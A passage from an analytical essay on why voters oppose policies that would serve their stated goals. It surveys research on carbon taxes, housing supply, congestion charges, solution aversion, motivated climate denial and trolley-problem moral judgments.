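In the 2020 working paper, Douenne and Fabre interpreted this as motivated reasoning, meaning that people who disliked the tax rejected evidence in its favour. Supporters did accept corrections more readily than opponents, and the difference was larger among the better educated, who are presumably better at finding reasons to dismiss unwelcome evidence. But distrust could produce a similar pattern. The survey introduced the plan as one the government was studying, and that government had just kept most of the carbon revenue for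 several years. If a driver thinks the €110 will never arrive, or will disappear in a later budget, she is right to expect a loss. The published version, *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), is more cautious and lists distrust, uncertainty and motivated reasoning as possible explanations. The survey can't separate them, and they have different remedies. A government could win over distrustful voters by paying the dividend before it raises the tax, but that might do little to persuade people who simply hate the tax.

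### What would happen if people believed the good news

People who expect to gain from the tax are more likely to accept it, but they may expect to gain because they like it. To find out whether the belief itself matters, Douenne and Fabre asked about versions of the plan that paid the dividend only to the poorest 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent of adults. A person at the 35th percentile of income was equally likely to see the 30 percent version, which would not pay her, or the 40 percent version, which would. Because chance decided which version she saw, they could compare people with similar incomes who would and would not receive the dividend.

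They conclude that people become about 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax if they believe they would not lose financially. Using a similar method based on the statement about scientific agreement, they estimate that believing the tax would work adds about 40 points. The working paper also estimates that approval could reach 90 percent if everyone held correct beliefs about how the tax would affect their own finances, the climate and the poor.

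The 50-point effect is less impressive than it sounds because it describes only the minority whose beliefs changed when they qualified for the dividend. These people may be unusually open to persuasion. For the version aimed at the poorest 20 percent, acceptance of the tax was only 7 points higher among those who qualified (43 percent) than among those who did not (36 percent). The researchers also counted "don't know" as acceptance. The study gives good evidence that expected losses cause opposition, but the 90 percent figure extends the result to people whom no argument in the survey had moved, and I don't expect a real campaign to come close to it.

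The timing also matters. In other surveys, taken before and after the protests, about half of French people accepted an unspecified increase in the carbon tax. Opinion can turn against such taxes quickly once they become an active political issue, as Anderson and colleagues found in a 2019 study of referendums in Washington State.

### Which beliefs go with support

The 20-country survey asked about many more policies, and people's answers depended heavily on what the government would do with the money. In high-income countries, support for a carbon tax was 38 percent if the government used the money for equal payments, 54 percent if it paid the poorest households, 63 percent if it funded environmental infrastructure, and 37 percent if it cut taxes on companies.

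A driver pays the same at the pump in all these cases, and the infrastructure version gives her no cheque. If she cared only about her bank balance, she should prefer the equal payments. A driver who prefers the infrastructure may doubt that the cheque would come, or expect to use the new trains, but a simpler explanation is that people are more willing to pay when they can see how the money would reduce emissions.

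Respondents in several European countries also preferred a ban on buying new petrol and diesel cars to a penalty of €10,000 or €100,000 for buying one. The penalty is milder for buyers, who can avoid it by doing what the ban would require, so their own costs can't explain the preference. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues suggest that people think it is unfair that the rich could pay to pollute.

To compare the possible reasons, the researchers asked people what they expected from a carbon tax with cash payments, a ban on combustion-engine cars and a green infrastructure programme. They then calculated how much of the variation in support each belief accounted for. Beliefs that the policies would reduce emissions and pollution accounted for 24 percent, the belief that one's own household would lose for about 15 percent, and the belief that poorer people would lose for 8 percent. Worry about the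 consequences of climate change accounted for about 4 percent. Income, age, politics, car use and other personal characteristics together accounted for only 17 percent, so it is difficult to predict someone's view of a carbon tax from these characteristics.

The figure for worry partly reflects how many people were already worried, since a belief that nearly everyone shares can't explain why they disagree. The other figures could be too high, because a person who hates a policy may say it won't work just to justify herself, as the French results suggest. To test for this, the researchers paid 1,000 Americans for correct answers about the climate and the policies, which should have discouraged insincere answers. Their answers hardly changed, and the link between beliefs and support stayed the same. This suggests that dishonest answers didn't inflate the figures much, though people can also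 sincerely persuade themselves that a policy they hate won't work.

### Explaining the policy and explaining the danger

The strongest evidence in the survey comes from an experiment with two short videos. Before asking about policy, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch one of the videos, both or neither. One was about the damage climate change would do in the viewer's own country. The other, five minutes long, explained how the three policies work, including their drawbacks. Its section on the carbon tax covered how much petrol prices would rise, how large the payment would be, and why people on low incomes would on average receive more than they paid.

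The video about policies increased support for the carbon tax in every country except Mexico. Support rose by about 15 points in Germany, where only 27 percent of those who saw no video supported the tax, and by about 9 points in China, where 79 percent did. Across all countries, the share who thought low-income people would gain from the tax rose from 30 to 47 percent.

The video about damage made people more worried but had little effect on their support for any of the policies. It did make them more willing to donate to a reforestation charity, sign a petition and change their own habits. The video about policies increased support for the policies but did not increase private action. This contrast makes it unlikely that people were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since that should have raised all of these measures. The contrast also fits the formula for what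 a means is worth, in which caring more about an outcome adds little to a policy's value if the policy seems unlikely to bring that outcome about.

The video may have succeeded where the French corrections mostly failed because it was longer and explained the mechanism, whereas the French survey only stated a conclusion. Timing may also have helped, since the video came at least two years after the height of the protests, when the tax was no longer the main subject of French politics. The second explanation worries me more, because a government proposing a carbon tax will usually have to defend it during a political fight.

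Experience in Canada and Switzerland supports that worry. Both countries returned carbon revenue to households, and Mildenberger and colleagues reported in 2022 that people there underestimated how much they received. Telling them the true amount barely changed support in Switzerland and reduced it in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. These people were judging an existing policy, and party loyalty seems to have mattered more than the amount they received. The Canadian government ended its consumer carbon charge in April 2025.

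### Housing and the belief that building won't help

Under a carbon tax, people pay a visible price for an uncertain benefit. Allowing more housing has no direct cost for most residents of a region, so opposition to it shows doubt about a policy's effects more clearly. Elmendorf and colleagues found that most city residents want lower prices and that most do not expect new building to produce them.

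This matters for a popular plan to get more homes built by moving decisions from towns and neighbourhoods, where people think about parking and views, to state governments. The journalist Jerusalem Demsas has argued that local control amplifies selfish concerns and hides voters' broader values. Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobdzija (2024), in *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing*, point out that state control will create support for building only if voters think building lowers prices. If they don't, a state government that follows public opinion may instead choose price controls and restrictions on investors.

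Voters who doubt that building more housing lowers prices are probably wrong. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy estimated in 2023 that after Auckland, New Zealand, allowed denser building across much of the city, rents were 20 to 30 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. The doubt is understandable, though. The American housing stock grew by only 0.7 percent a year between 2008 and 2023, so few people have ever seen a building boom bring prices down, and the new flats they have seen were expensive ones in expensive districts.

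Nall and colleagues found that majorities blamed landlords and developers for high prices, and that these opinions were far more stable than their predictions about supply. In a 2019 experiment by Paavo Monkkonen and Michael Manville, emphasising a developer's profits lowered support for a project by 20 points. William Marble and Clayton Nall reported in 2021 that liberal homeowners responded better to hearing that nearby apartments would help lower- and middle-income families than to hearing that the apartments would reduce prices. A developer's profit doesn't change how many homes a building adds or how much it reduces rents, so many people seem to be judging whether the developer deserves the money, which is closer to an objection about fairness than to a forecast about rents.

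Some housing reforms have passed despite the public's doubts. Matt Grossmann noted in an interview with Elmendorf for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that housing advocates have won changes to state policy and a new federal law while much of the public still blames landlords and developers. Legislators can evidently act even when most voters don't understand how a reform works, particularly if most voters have weak opinions on the subject.

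### Renters who want building somewhere else

Some people want more building but resist it near their own homes. Michael Hankinson's *When Do Renters Behave Like Homeowners?* (2017) tests the usual assumption that homeowners behave this way, to protect their views and the value of their houses, while renters want lower rents and have less reason to object. It uses a national survey of 3,019 people and an exit poll of 1,660 voters in San Francisco's 2015 election.

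In the exit poll, 84 percent of renters and 73 percent of homeowners supported a 10 percent increase in the city's housing, according to Housing Perspectives (2017), the blog of Harvard's housing research centre. 62 percent of renters and 40 percent of homeowners supported a ban on building market-rate homes (those without subsidised rents) in their own neighbourhood. If the same renters answered both questions, at least 46 percent of them supported both the increase and the ban.

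The two questions differ in more than distance, because one was about housing in general and the other was about market-rate housing, which many renters dislike wherever it is. To deal with this, the national survey showed people pairs of imaginary buildings that varied randomly in distance from their home, height, share of affordable units and other features, and asked which they preferred. *When Do Renters Behave Like Homeowners?* (Hankinson) reports in its abstract that homeowners were sensitive to distance and renters typically were not. But renters in expensive cities resisted nearby market-rate buildings about as much as homeowners did, while still supporting more housing across the city.

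Hankinson explains this by considering a renter in one of the last affordable parts of an expensive city. One new block of flats adds too little to the city's supply to lower her rent noticeably. But it may signal to other developers that her street is a bargain, and her landlord may renovate and evict her. She expects the whole city to share the benefit while the harm falls on her.

She is probably mistaken about that cost. *Local Effects of Large New Apartment Buildings in Low-Income Areas* (Asquith, Mast and Reed, 2023) found that such buildings reduced nearby rents, and most other studies have found no increase, with exceptions in run-down districts. So what looks like a refusal to accept a local cost depends partly on a doubtful belief about how new buildings affect rents.

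Even if every renter were right about her own street, the city could end up with less housing than its residents want. Hankinson imagines two cities whose residents all want more housing in the city but not in their own neighbourhoods. One city votes on the total and approves it. The other lets each neighbourhood decide on its own projects, and each rejects them. American cities have moved towards the second arrangement since the 1960s, when federal programmes began requiring residents to take part in planning. Such a shortage can arise without any resident contradicting herself, and changing who decides may do more to fix it than persuading residents.

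### Voting against higher pay in the laboratory

Surveys can't easily rule out distrust of government or hidden costs. Laboratory experiments can remove most of these complications by letting people vote on simple rules for a game and paying them according to the result. Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Erik Eyster (2018) did this in *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*.

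Their players faced a social dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. Suppose two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 5 each if both are selfish. If only one is selfish, that player gets 11 and the other gets 3. Whatever the other player does, being selfish pays 2 more, so both are selfish and get 5. Now add a tax of 1 on cooperating and 4 on being selfish, and throw the revenue away. Every outcome is worse than before:

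| | No tax | With the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 each | 8 each |
| Both selfish | 5 each | 1 each |
| One selfish, one cooperating | 11 and 3 | 7 and 2 |

But the tax also makes cooperating the better choice. If the other player cooperates, a player now earns 8 by cooperating and 7 by being selfish. If the other player is selfish, those earnings are 2 and 1. Two sensible players will therefore cooperate and get 8 each, which is 3 more than they got without the tax. Someone who assumes that nobody will change their behaviour expects their earnings to fall from 5 to 1 and votes no.

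In the experiment, a majority voted against such rules, which had direct costs but would have left them better off. When the researchers reversed the choice, people voted for rules that offered direct benefits but would trap them in a dilemma. Players underestimated how much a new rule would change others' behaviour, and the researchers showed that this mistake affected their votes. Players didn't have to trust a government to return the revenue, and no richer player could buy a way out, so failing to predict others' behaviour was enough to produce opposition that looks like a refusal to pay.

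French respondents did not quite make this mistake, since they predicted the fall in fuel use well. The mistake fits congestion charges better, because a driver can easily work out what she would pay, but to see the benefit she has to imagine other drivers staying off the road.

Kallbekken, Kroll and Cherry (2011) studied another source of opposition in *Do You Not Like Pigou, or Do You Not Understand Him?* The title refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm other people. Players in the experiment traded in a market where each purchase imposed a cost on the others. They voted on a charge that would correct the problem, with the revenue returned in different ways. The charge got less support when the researchers called it a tax than when they called the same charge a fee. Some people evidently oppose taxes because of the word, and better forecasts would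 not change that.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm ran something close to a full-scale version of these experiments. In a trial from January to July 2006, the city charged drivers for crossing into or out of the centre on weekdays. Only about a third of residents supported the charge beforehand. During the trial, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, queues shortened visibly, and support rose to around half. In a referendum that September, a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. It became permanent in August 2007, and within a few years roughly two thirds or more of residents supported it.

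The obvious explanation is that people doubted the charge would work and then saw that it did. It may also have cost them less than they had feared, because many drove into the centre only occasionally or could easily change their plans. If so, the residents resembled the players in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment, who saw what a rule would cost them but missed how it would change other people's behaviour.

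However, support continued to rise after the trial, when residents already knew how the charge affected traffic. Jonas Eliasson, a transport researcher who helped to design the charge, has argued that familiarity also mattered. People tend to prefer existing arrangements, and a charge that is part of daily life no longer feels like a loss. The city had also added bus services for the trial, and the government later promised to spend the revenue on roads, so residents in 2008 were judging a somewhat different package than in 2005.

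Gothenburg helps separate these explanations. The city introduced a similar charge in January 2013, but it had less congestion to remove, so the benefit was smaller. Support rose there as well. In *Why Experience Changes Attitudes to Congestion Pricing*, Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016) surveyed people before and after the charge began. They found that changes in people's beliefs about its effects could not account for the rise, and concluded that the most likely cause was a preference for the existing arrangement. Even so, 57 percent of Gothenburg's voters rejected the charge in an advisory referendum in 2014, though the city kept it.

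## Doubting a problem because the remedy is disliked

Most people who oppose a carbon tax accept that climate change is a serious problem, so there is a gap between the end they favour and the means they reject. Other opponents have no such gap, because they doubt that there is much of a problem to solve. Some of them find the evidence weak, but others may show what Campbell and Kay (2014) called *solution aversion*, which means doubting a problem, or its seriousness, because one dislikes the remedy linked to it.

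The formula for what a policy is worth needs one more term to describe this. Let q be how likely a person thinks it is that the problem is real, and let p0 and p1 be the chances of avoiding the damage, if it is real, without the policy and with it. The policy is then worth

q × (p1 − p0) × v − c

Suppose a driver puts v at 100, thinks a carbon tax would raise the chance of avoiding the damage by 0.3, and puts its cost to her at 40. If q, her probability that the problem is real, is 0.9, the tax is worth 27 − 40, or −13. She can consistently oppose it, but she has to admit that she would rather run a serious risk than pay. If she lowers q to 0.1, the tax is worth 3 − 40, or −37, and she no longer has to admit that. Her opposition was already consistent, but the doubt makes it more comfortable. In Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, Troy Campbell, then a doctoral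 student at Duke University, said, "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

### When a remedy is evidence about the problem

The driver mistakenly lets the cost of the remedy change her estimate of the problem. If a builder tells a homeowner that her roof leaks and the repair will cost £10,000, the price doesn't affect whether water is coming in.

The more a tax would cost her, the surer she should be before supporting it. With the driver's figures for v and the tax's effect, a tax that cost her 10 would be worth supporting once q passed 0.33, while one that cost her 20 would need a q of 0.67. Someone who calls the case for an expensive policy unproven may mean only that the evidence falls short of the higher figure, which is reasonable. A numerical estimate of future warming is harder to interpret that way, so a person who lowers hers on hearing about a tax has probably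 made a mistake.

The most common exception is distrust of a source that seems to be selling the remedy. Suppose the homeowner thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a leak. An independent surveyor reports leaks in 90 percent of houses that have them and 10 percent of houses that don't, so if the surveyor reports a leak, she should be 90 percent sure there is one. A builder who wants the work reports leaks in 95 percent of houses that have them and 60 percent of houses that don't, so the same report from the builder should make her only 61 percent sure. A higher price can strengthen her doubt, because the builder gains more from a false report.

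A voter may reason in the same way about campaigners who wanted more regulation long before they mentioned the climate. If they call warming an emergency but won't consider nuclear power, she might also infer that they are less alarmed than they claim. In a 2020 experiment by Risa Palm, Toby Bolsen and Justin Kingsland, messages that asked people to change their behaviour lowered trust in climate scientists. If people took the request as a sign that the scientists were campaigning, they were judging the source, as the homeowner judges the builder. They may have judged it wrongly, but that is a different error from doubting a problem because they dislike the remedy.

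Forecasts are another exception, because an effective remedy would reduce the warming being forecast. Someone who expects governments to adopt a strict and effective policy should predict less warming than someone who expects a weak one.

### Campbell and Kay's four studies

Campbell and Kay began with the fact that Republicans are more sceptical of climate science than Democrats. Some researchers had proposed that the two groups differ in how much they fear the problem. According to Duke Today, Campbell and Kay concluded that the difference may have more to do with Republicans' opposition to government regulation, the best-known remedy. A correlation between scepticism and opposition to regulation can't show which came first, since a person who doubts climate change for some other reason has good grounds to dislike expensive measures against it.

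In the second study, the researchers assigned the remedy at random, which deals with that problem. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, and then evaluated a policy to address the warming. The policy was either a tax on carbon emissions or another form of regulation, or it relied on the free market, for example through innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 22 percent of those who read about regulation expected temperatures to rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55 percent of those who read about the free market. Democrats gave similar answers whichever remedy they read about.

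The Bangor Daily News article *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) reports that 17 and 64 percent of Republicans in this experiment agreed with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Those figures match a different measure of belief in the same experiment.

The result is hard to explain as a sensible forecast, because Republicans would have had to expect regulation to prevent more warming than green technology, and few of them are likely to think so. But "aversion" may not be the right word either. Campbell and Kay compared two remedies, so regulation may have lowered Republicans' estimates or green technology may have raised them. And 45 percent of Republicans who read about the free market still expected less warming than the statement predicted, so dislike of regulation can't be the only source of their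 doubt.

Campbell and Kay's third study covered air pollution that harms the lungs and analysed only Republicans. Participants read strong warnings from the American Lung Association, a health charity, and a proposed policy. Bangor Daily News reported that those with unusually strong free-market views were especially likely to accept the warnings when the policy fitted those views. Because everyone belonged to the same party, party membership alone can't explain this. Campbell told VICE News that the effect was "about ideology not about party membership". But the strongest believers in free markets may also be the most loyal Republicans, so the study only partly separates ideology from party loyalty.

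In the fourth study, the researchers looked for the same effect among people with liberal views on guns. Participants considered violent home break-ins alongside a proposal either to loosen or to tighten gun laws. When the proposal was to loosen the laws, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen. This is evidence that the effect is not confined to conservatives or to people who distrust science. However, distrust of the source is also easiest to defend in this study, because gun-rights campaigners often cite dangerous intruders as a reason to own a gun. A supporter of gun control who sees break-ins paired with looser laws may suspect that someone has picked the figures to make a case.

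Brookfield's *Motivated disbelief in immigration policy* extended the idea to immigration. Conservative participants read about harms that undocumented immigrants experience in the United States, and those who then read about a policy that clashed with their ideology minimised the problem.

### How large the effect could be

Campbell and Kay assigned the remedy at random, which avoided a weakness in much of the research on politics and climate beliefs. Researchers cannot assign people to a party, so when Republicans and Democrats respond differently to the same evidence, the cause may be a wish to reach a certain conclusion, or it may be different prior beliefs and trusted sources. Campbell and Kay could at least show that the remedy caused the difference in responses they found.

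The three experiments were small, however, with between 120 and 188 participants each. Even if the climate experiment was the largest and half its participants were Republicans, only 47 Republicans would have read each version of the policy. The margin of error on the 33-point difference would then be about 19 points either way, so the true difference could be anything from 14 to 52 points. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because a modest effect reaches statistical significance in a small sample only when chance inflates it.

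The change in belief may also look larger than it was because the researchers counted everyone who predicted at least 3.2 degrees as agreeing. If many Republicans' estimates were close to that figure, a shift of a few tenths of a degree could have moved a large share of them across it. The 33-point difference in agreement could therefore reflect a small change in the average Republican's estimate.

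### The 2026 megastudy

Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues published much stronger evidence on climate messages in January 2026, in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. They first repeated earlier work in five studies with 3,216 participants and found limited evidence that three highly cited strategies persuaded people. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on the attitudes and behaviour of 13,544 Americans. *Nature Climate Change* had accepted their plan in principle in August 2023, committing itself to publish the results whether or not the messages worked.

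Six of the ten messages changed several prespecified attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. None increased donations to environmental causes. The messages worked about equally well on members of both parties, which is evidence against theories that messages work best on the audiences they suit. According to the Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment's *How to talk about climate change across political divides*, messages about scientists' agreement that humans are causing climate change increased belief in a warming world the most, but only by a few points.

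Campbell and Kay co-authored the megastudy with several researchers known for other climate messages, so their free-market remedy was probably among the strategies tested. But the abstract doesn't list the ten messages or the three used in the replications, and it gives no separate result for that remedy among Republicans.

If the free-market remedy was one of the ten, it evidently had nothing like its original effect, because Voelkel and colleagues would have noticed a large increase in belief among Republicans and none among Democrats. If it was one of the three strategies in the replications, the evidence for it there was limited. If they left it out, the megastudy still makes 33 points look implausible as the effect of a short text, since even 4 points was a good result for six of the field's best-known messages.

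A real effect might have shrunk for two reasons. A test of persuasion would normally compare the free-market message with no message, while Campbell and Kay compared it with a message about regulation. If regulation lowers belief and free markets raise it, their comparison combines both changes and would show a larger effect than the usual test. Green technology may also have lost its appeal to Republicans since 2014, as electric cars and wind farms became partisan issues. Neither reason comes close to explaining a drop from 33 points to 4, so any effect of this kind in the general public is probably small.

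### Convenient beliefs about scientists

Solution aversion is one kind of motivated reasoning. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, looked for another, in which people deny climate change to excuse their own selfishness. They randomly assigned 4,000 American adults to five groups.

People in the first group learned that $20 would go to an organisation that fights climate change unless they took it for themselves. People in the second group divided $20 between two such organisations and could keep none of it. Both groups then had to estimate, without warning, how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that human activity is the main cause of recent warming, and they could earn up to $4 for accuracy. People who had taken the $20 had a motive to believe that many scientists were doubtful, because the donation would then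 seem less important.

About 41 percent of the first group took the money. Stoetzer and Zimmermann had predicted that this group would guess higher than the second, but its average guess was 33.3 doubtful scientists, slightly below the second group's 35.6. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The 95 percent confidence interval includes an increase of at most 0.8 scientists. If only the people who took the money had adjusted their beliefs, that would be an increase of about 2 scientists among them.

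The third and fourth groups made the same two choices about money, but instead of guessing about scientists, they then picked between a video that followed the science and one that played down climate change. Slightly fewer people chose the slanted video in the group that could take the money (49.7 percent) than in the group that couldn't (51.5 percent). The fifth group saw the money and the videos on one page, so they knew an excuse was available before deciding whether to be selfish. About 44 percent took the money, compared with 41 percent of those who learned about the videos afterwards, and again chance could explain the difference.

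Stoetzer and Zimmermann checked that their questions could detect political differences. Among people who could not take the money, Republicans' guesses of the number of doubtful scientists were 13 higher than Democrats', and 60 percent of Republicans picked the slanted video, compared with 39 percent of Democrats. They suggest that people may not need an excuse because they see nothing wrong with harming the climate, or that loyalty to a political group may matter more to them than thinking well of themselves.

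This experiment doesn't directly contradict Campbell and Kay, because nobody in it read about a disliked policy. A person may also care much more about defending her view of government than about justifying $20. But if people changed their beliefs about climate change whenever it was convenient, some sign of it should have appeared among the 4,000 participants. The payment for accuracy may matter too. Someone who dislikes a carbon tax can give a low temperature estimate to object to the tax, without believing the estimate. Paying people for accurate guesses about what scientists think, as Stoetzer and Zimmermann did, makes that kind of protest cost them money. Nobody appears to have combined such payments with Campbell and Kay's two remedies.

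### The remedy or the party behind it

Americans associate regulation with Democrats, so a Republican who reads about a carbon tax learns about the remedy and also who probably wants it. A 2014 experiment shows how much knowing who wants a policy can matter. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) report in *Reply to Weber (2018)* that they told Americans a carbon-pricing policy was proposed by either Democratic or Republican members of Congress. The policy was either a carbon tax that returned its revenue or a cap-and-trade programme, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits.

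Among Republican participants, 39 percent opposed the policy when Democrats in Congress proposed it, and 21 percent opposed it when Republicans in Congress did. Democratic participants also opposed the policy less when their own party proposed it, with opposition falling from 16 percent to 7 percent. The policies were the same in each case, so the difference can't reflect anyone's objection to taxes or regulation. The experiment included 433 Republicans, more than twice the total number of participants in any of Campbell and Kay's experiments.

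The party cue changed support for a policy, while Campbell and Kay's remedies changed belief in a problem. To show that party loyalty explains their result, a researcher would have to attach each party's name to each remedy and then ask participants how much warming they expect. If Republicans expected more warming after reading about a Republican carbon tax than about a Democratic one, the sponsor would be influencing their belief. If they doubted the warming whenever the remedy was a tax, whichever party proposed it, Campbell and Kay's explanation would have much stronger support.

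Van Boven and colleagues also found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for the carbon-pricing policy, particularly among Republicans and independents. The natural interpretation is that people who doubt the problem see no need for the policy, but the researchers point out that solution aversion could also explain the result, with dislike of the policy causing the doubt. Their measure of belief complicates both interpretations because it included whether reducing greenhouse gas emissions would reduce climate change. That is partly an efficacy belief, and someone who rejects it has a consistent reason to oppose the policy even if she has no doubt that the planet is warming.

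Many people who believed in climate change were unenthusiastic about the policy. Solution aversion can't explain their opposition, since they still accepted that the problem was real. When Van Boven and colleagues controlled for belief in climate change, whether the policy's sponsor matched a person's party still helped to predict their support.

### Preparing for climate change instead of limiting it

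If Republicans doubt climate change because they dislike its usual remedies, they should find it easier to accept when they like the remedy better. *Mitigation* limits climate change itself, mainly by cutting emissions, while *adaptation* prepares for its effects, for instance by strengthening buildings against storms. Adaptation fits some conservative values better because it can appeal to self-reliance and protection from danger. Conservative think tanks have also attacked it less. Ron DeSantis in Florida and Greg Abbott in Texas, both Republican governors, have funded large projects to protect their states without directly acknowledging a need to address climate change.

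Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025), in *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*, asked 1,516 Republicans matching questions about adaptation and mitigation in December 2024. The adaptation questions mentioned only extreme weather for half of the participants and attributed that weather to human-induced climate change for the other half.

On a scale from 1 to 7, Republicans rated adaptation policies at 4.41 and mitigation policies at 4.18 on average. Nearly all of this difference came from the people whose questions mentioned only the weather:

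| Republicans' average support, 1 to 7 | Weather only | Weather caused by climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation policies | 4.59 | 4.23 |
| Mitigation policies | 4.18 | 4.17 |

The adaptation policies included stricter government rules on building and compulsory insurance for businesses in risky areas, neither of which is a free-market remedy. Republicans still rated the package above the midpoint, but their support fell when the questions named climate change as the cause. This resembles solution aversion in reverse, because the description of the problem changed how much people liked the same policies. Daniel Chapman and Brian Lickel found something similar in 2016. Climate sceptics were less willing to give to the victims of a famine caused by drought when they read that climate change had caused the drought.

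These results fit a general dislike of the subject at least as well as they fit a dislike of regulation. The words "climate change" may now remind many Republicans of people and policies they oppose, which would lower their support for anything presented with those words. Support fell mostly among strong Republicans, whose rating of the adaptation policies dropped from 4.51 to 4.02, while the rating among weaker Republicans hardly changed. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the difference in how the two groups responded was not statistically significant.

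The survey also contains a rough test of solution aversion. Half the participants had just considered climate change together with adaptation, a remedy that is easier for Republicans to accept. If an acceptable remedy makes a problem easier to believe in, this half should have believed in climate change more than the half who had read only about weather. Their averages were 4.23 and 4.22. The test is weak, since the questions didn't present adaptation as an answer to climate change the way Campbell and Kay presented green technology, and many participants were lukewarm about the adaptation policies. But it doesn't support the idea that a more acceptable remedy is enough to change minds about the problem.

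When Bayes and colleagues asked about personal behaviour, the order reversed. Republicans said they were more likely to take mitigation steps, such as buying efficient light bulbs, than adaptation steps, such as buying sandbags or extra insurance. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 2.97 for mitigation and 2.73 for adaptation. The researchers suggest that light bulbs are more familiar and save money, so the difference in cost may have outweighed any ideological advantage adaptation had.

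### Changing beliefs without changing policy views

In Campbell and Kay's account, dislike of a policy causes doubt about the problem. If that is right, removing the doubt should do little to increase support for the policy, because the dislike remains. The broadest evidence on this comes from *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021), which combined 76 experiments with 76,033 American participants. Messages intended to strengthen attitudes about climate change did so by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, which would be about an eighth of a point on the seven-point belief scale that Bayes and colleagues used. The effect was smaller for policy support than for belief in climate change.

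*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result. The researchers told 10,527 people that scientists agree humans are changing the climate. The message substantially corrected people's ideas of what scientists think, slightly increased their belief in climate change and their worry about it, and had no direct effect on their support for public action. It worked better on people with right-leaning views, who had more misperceptions to correct.

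Solution aversion would lead one to expect both findings, but a plain gap would also produce them. A person who already thinks a carbon tax costs too much or won't work has no reason to change her mind about it when she becomes slightly more certain that the planet is warming. In the formula, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 3 to the value of the driver's tax, which she still rates at −13. Rode and colleagues also did not find that the messages worked significantly worse on conservatives. One would expect that difference if conservatives were defending themselves against an unwelcome conclusion.

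The same analysis suggests that doubt is easier to create than to remove. Messages designed to make people sceptical, such as misinformation, lowered belief and related attitudes by 0.29 standard deviations, more than three times the effect of messages meant to reduce doubt. That estimate rests on only 14 studies. If it is roughly right, people who dislike a remedy may not need to invent reasons to doubt the problem, because campaigners who share their dislike can supply them. What people had read would then contribute as much to their doubt as what they wished were true, and an experiment that varies only the remedy would miss most of that doubt.

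## Approving the result while judging the means wrong

Someone can correctly judge that a problem is serious, that a remedy would work and that she would give up almost nothing for it, and still oppose the remedy because she thinks it wrongs somebody. For example, she may want every patient with failing kidneys to get a transplant but hold the moral constraint that nobody should ever buy a kidney.

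Much of the research on constraints uses imaginary emergencies because they let a researcher keep the result the same and change only how someone brings it about.

### Diverting the trolley and pushing the man

In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. In the footbridge case, he can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path, which also kills one person and saves five.

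Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put both cases to 70,000 website visitors. Averaged across countries, 81 percent would divert the trolley and 51 percent would push the man. Everyone answered both questions, so at least 30 percent accepted diverting the trolley but not pushing the man.

The traditional explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a side effect. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the victim escapes. If the worker on the side track jumps clear, the five still live, so his death would have been a side effect. If the man on the bridge runs away, the plan fails, because the bystander needs his body to stop the trolley.

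Approval varies a lot between samples. In *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, Feltz and May (2017) cite an example from earlier work in which 85 percent approved in the switch case and 12 percent in the footbridge case. Awad and colleagues' figure of 51 percent may be too high for the general public, because about a third of their participants were young, college-educated men and all the participants had chosen to take part. The ranking of the cases by approval is more reliable, since it was the same in all 42 countries.

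Pushing also differs from diverting in that the bystander uses his own strength against the victim. The loop case removes that difference. The side track curves back towards the five, and only the body of the one worker on it will stop the trolley, so his death is a means even though nobody pushes him. In the same survey, 72 percent accepted diverting the trolley, 9 points lower than in the switch case and 21 points higher than in the footbridge case. The push seems to matter more than the use of a person as a means. However, many people find it hard to say whether the bystander in the loop case intends the death or only foresees it.

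Feltz and May pooled 101 studies with 24,058 participants and reached a similar conclusion. People judged harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect, by 0.99 standard deviations when the harm involved bodily contact and by 0.41 when it did not. These figures come from studies that used a rating scale and gave the two kinds of case to separate groups. Few public policies require harming people through bodily contact, so the smaller figure is the better guide to how this distinction affects opinions about policy.

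*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of force in 45 countries. People in Eastern, Southern and Western countries all found it less acceptable to kill by personal force. It was clear only in the West that force mattered more when the death was a means. The main analysis excluded 80.6 percent of the 27,502 participants, often because they already knew such dilemmas. That left only a few hundred people in the East for this test, so the unclear result there is weak evidence about culture.

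### Harm by doing nothing

A bystander who refuses to push the man also refuses to act, and people tend to judge harm caused by action as worse than the same harm caused by omission. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) call this the action principle. Psychologists usually call it *omission bias*, a term that implies it is a mistake. They have since reported it in language models too.

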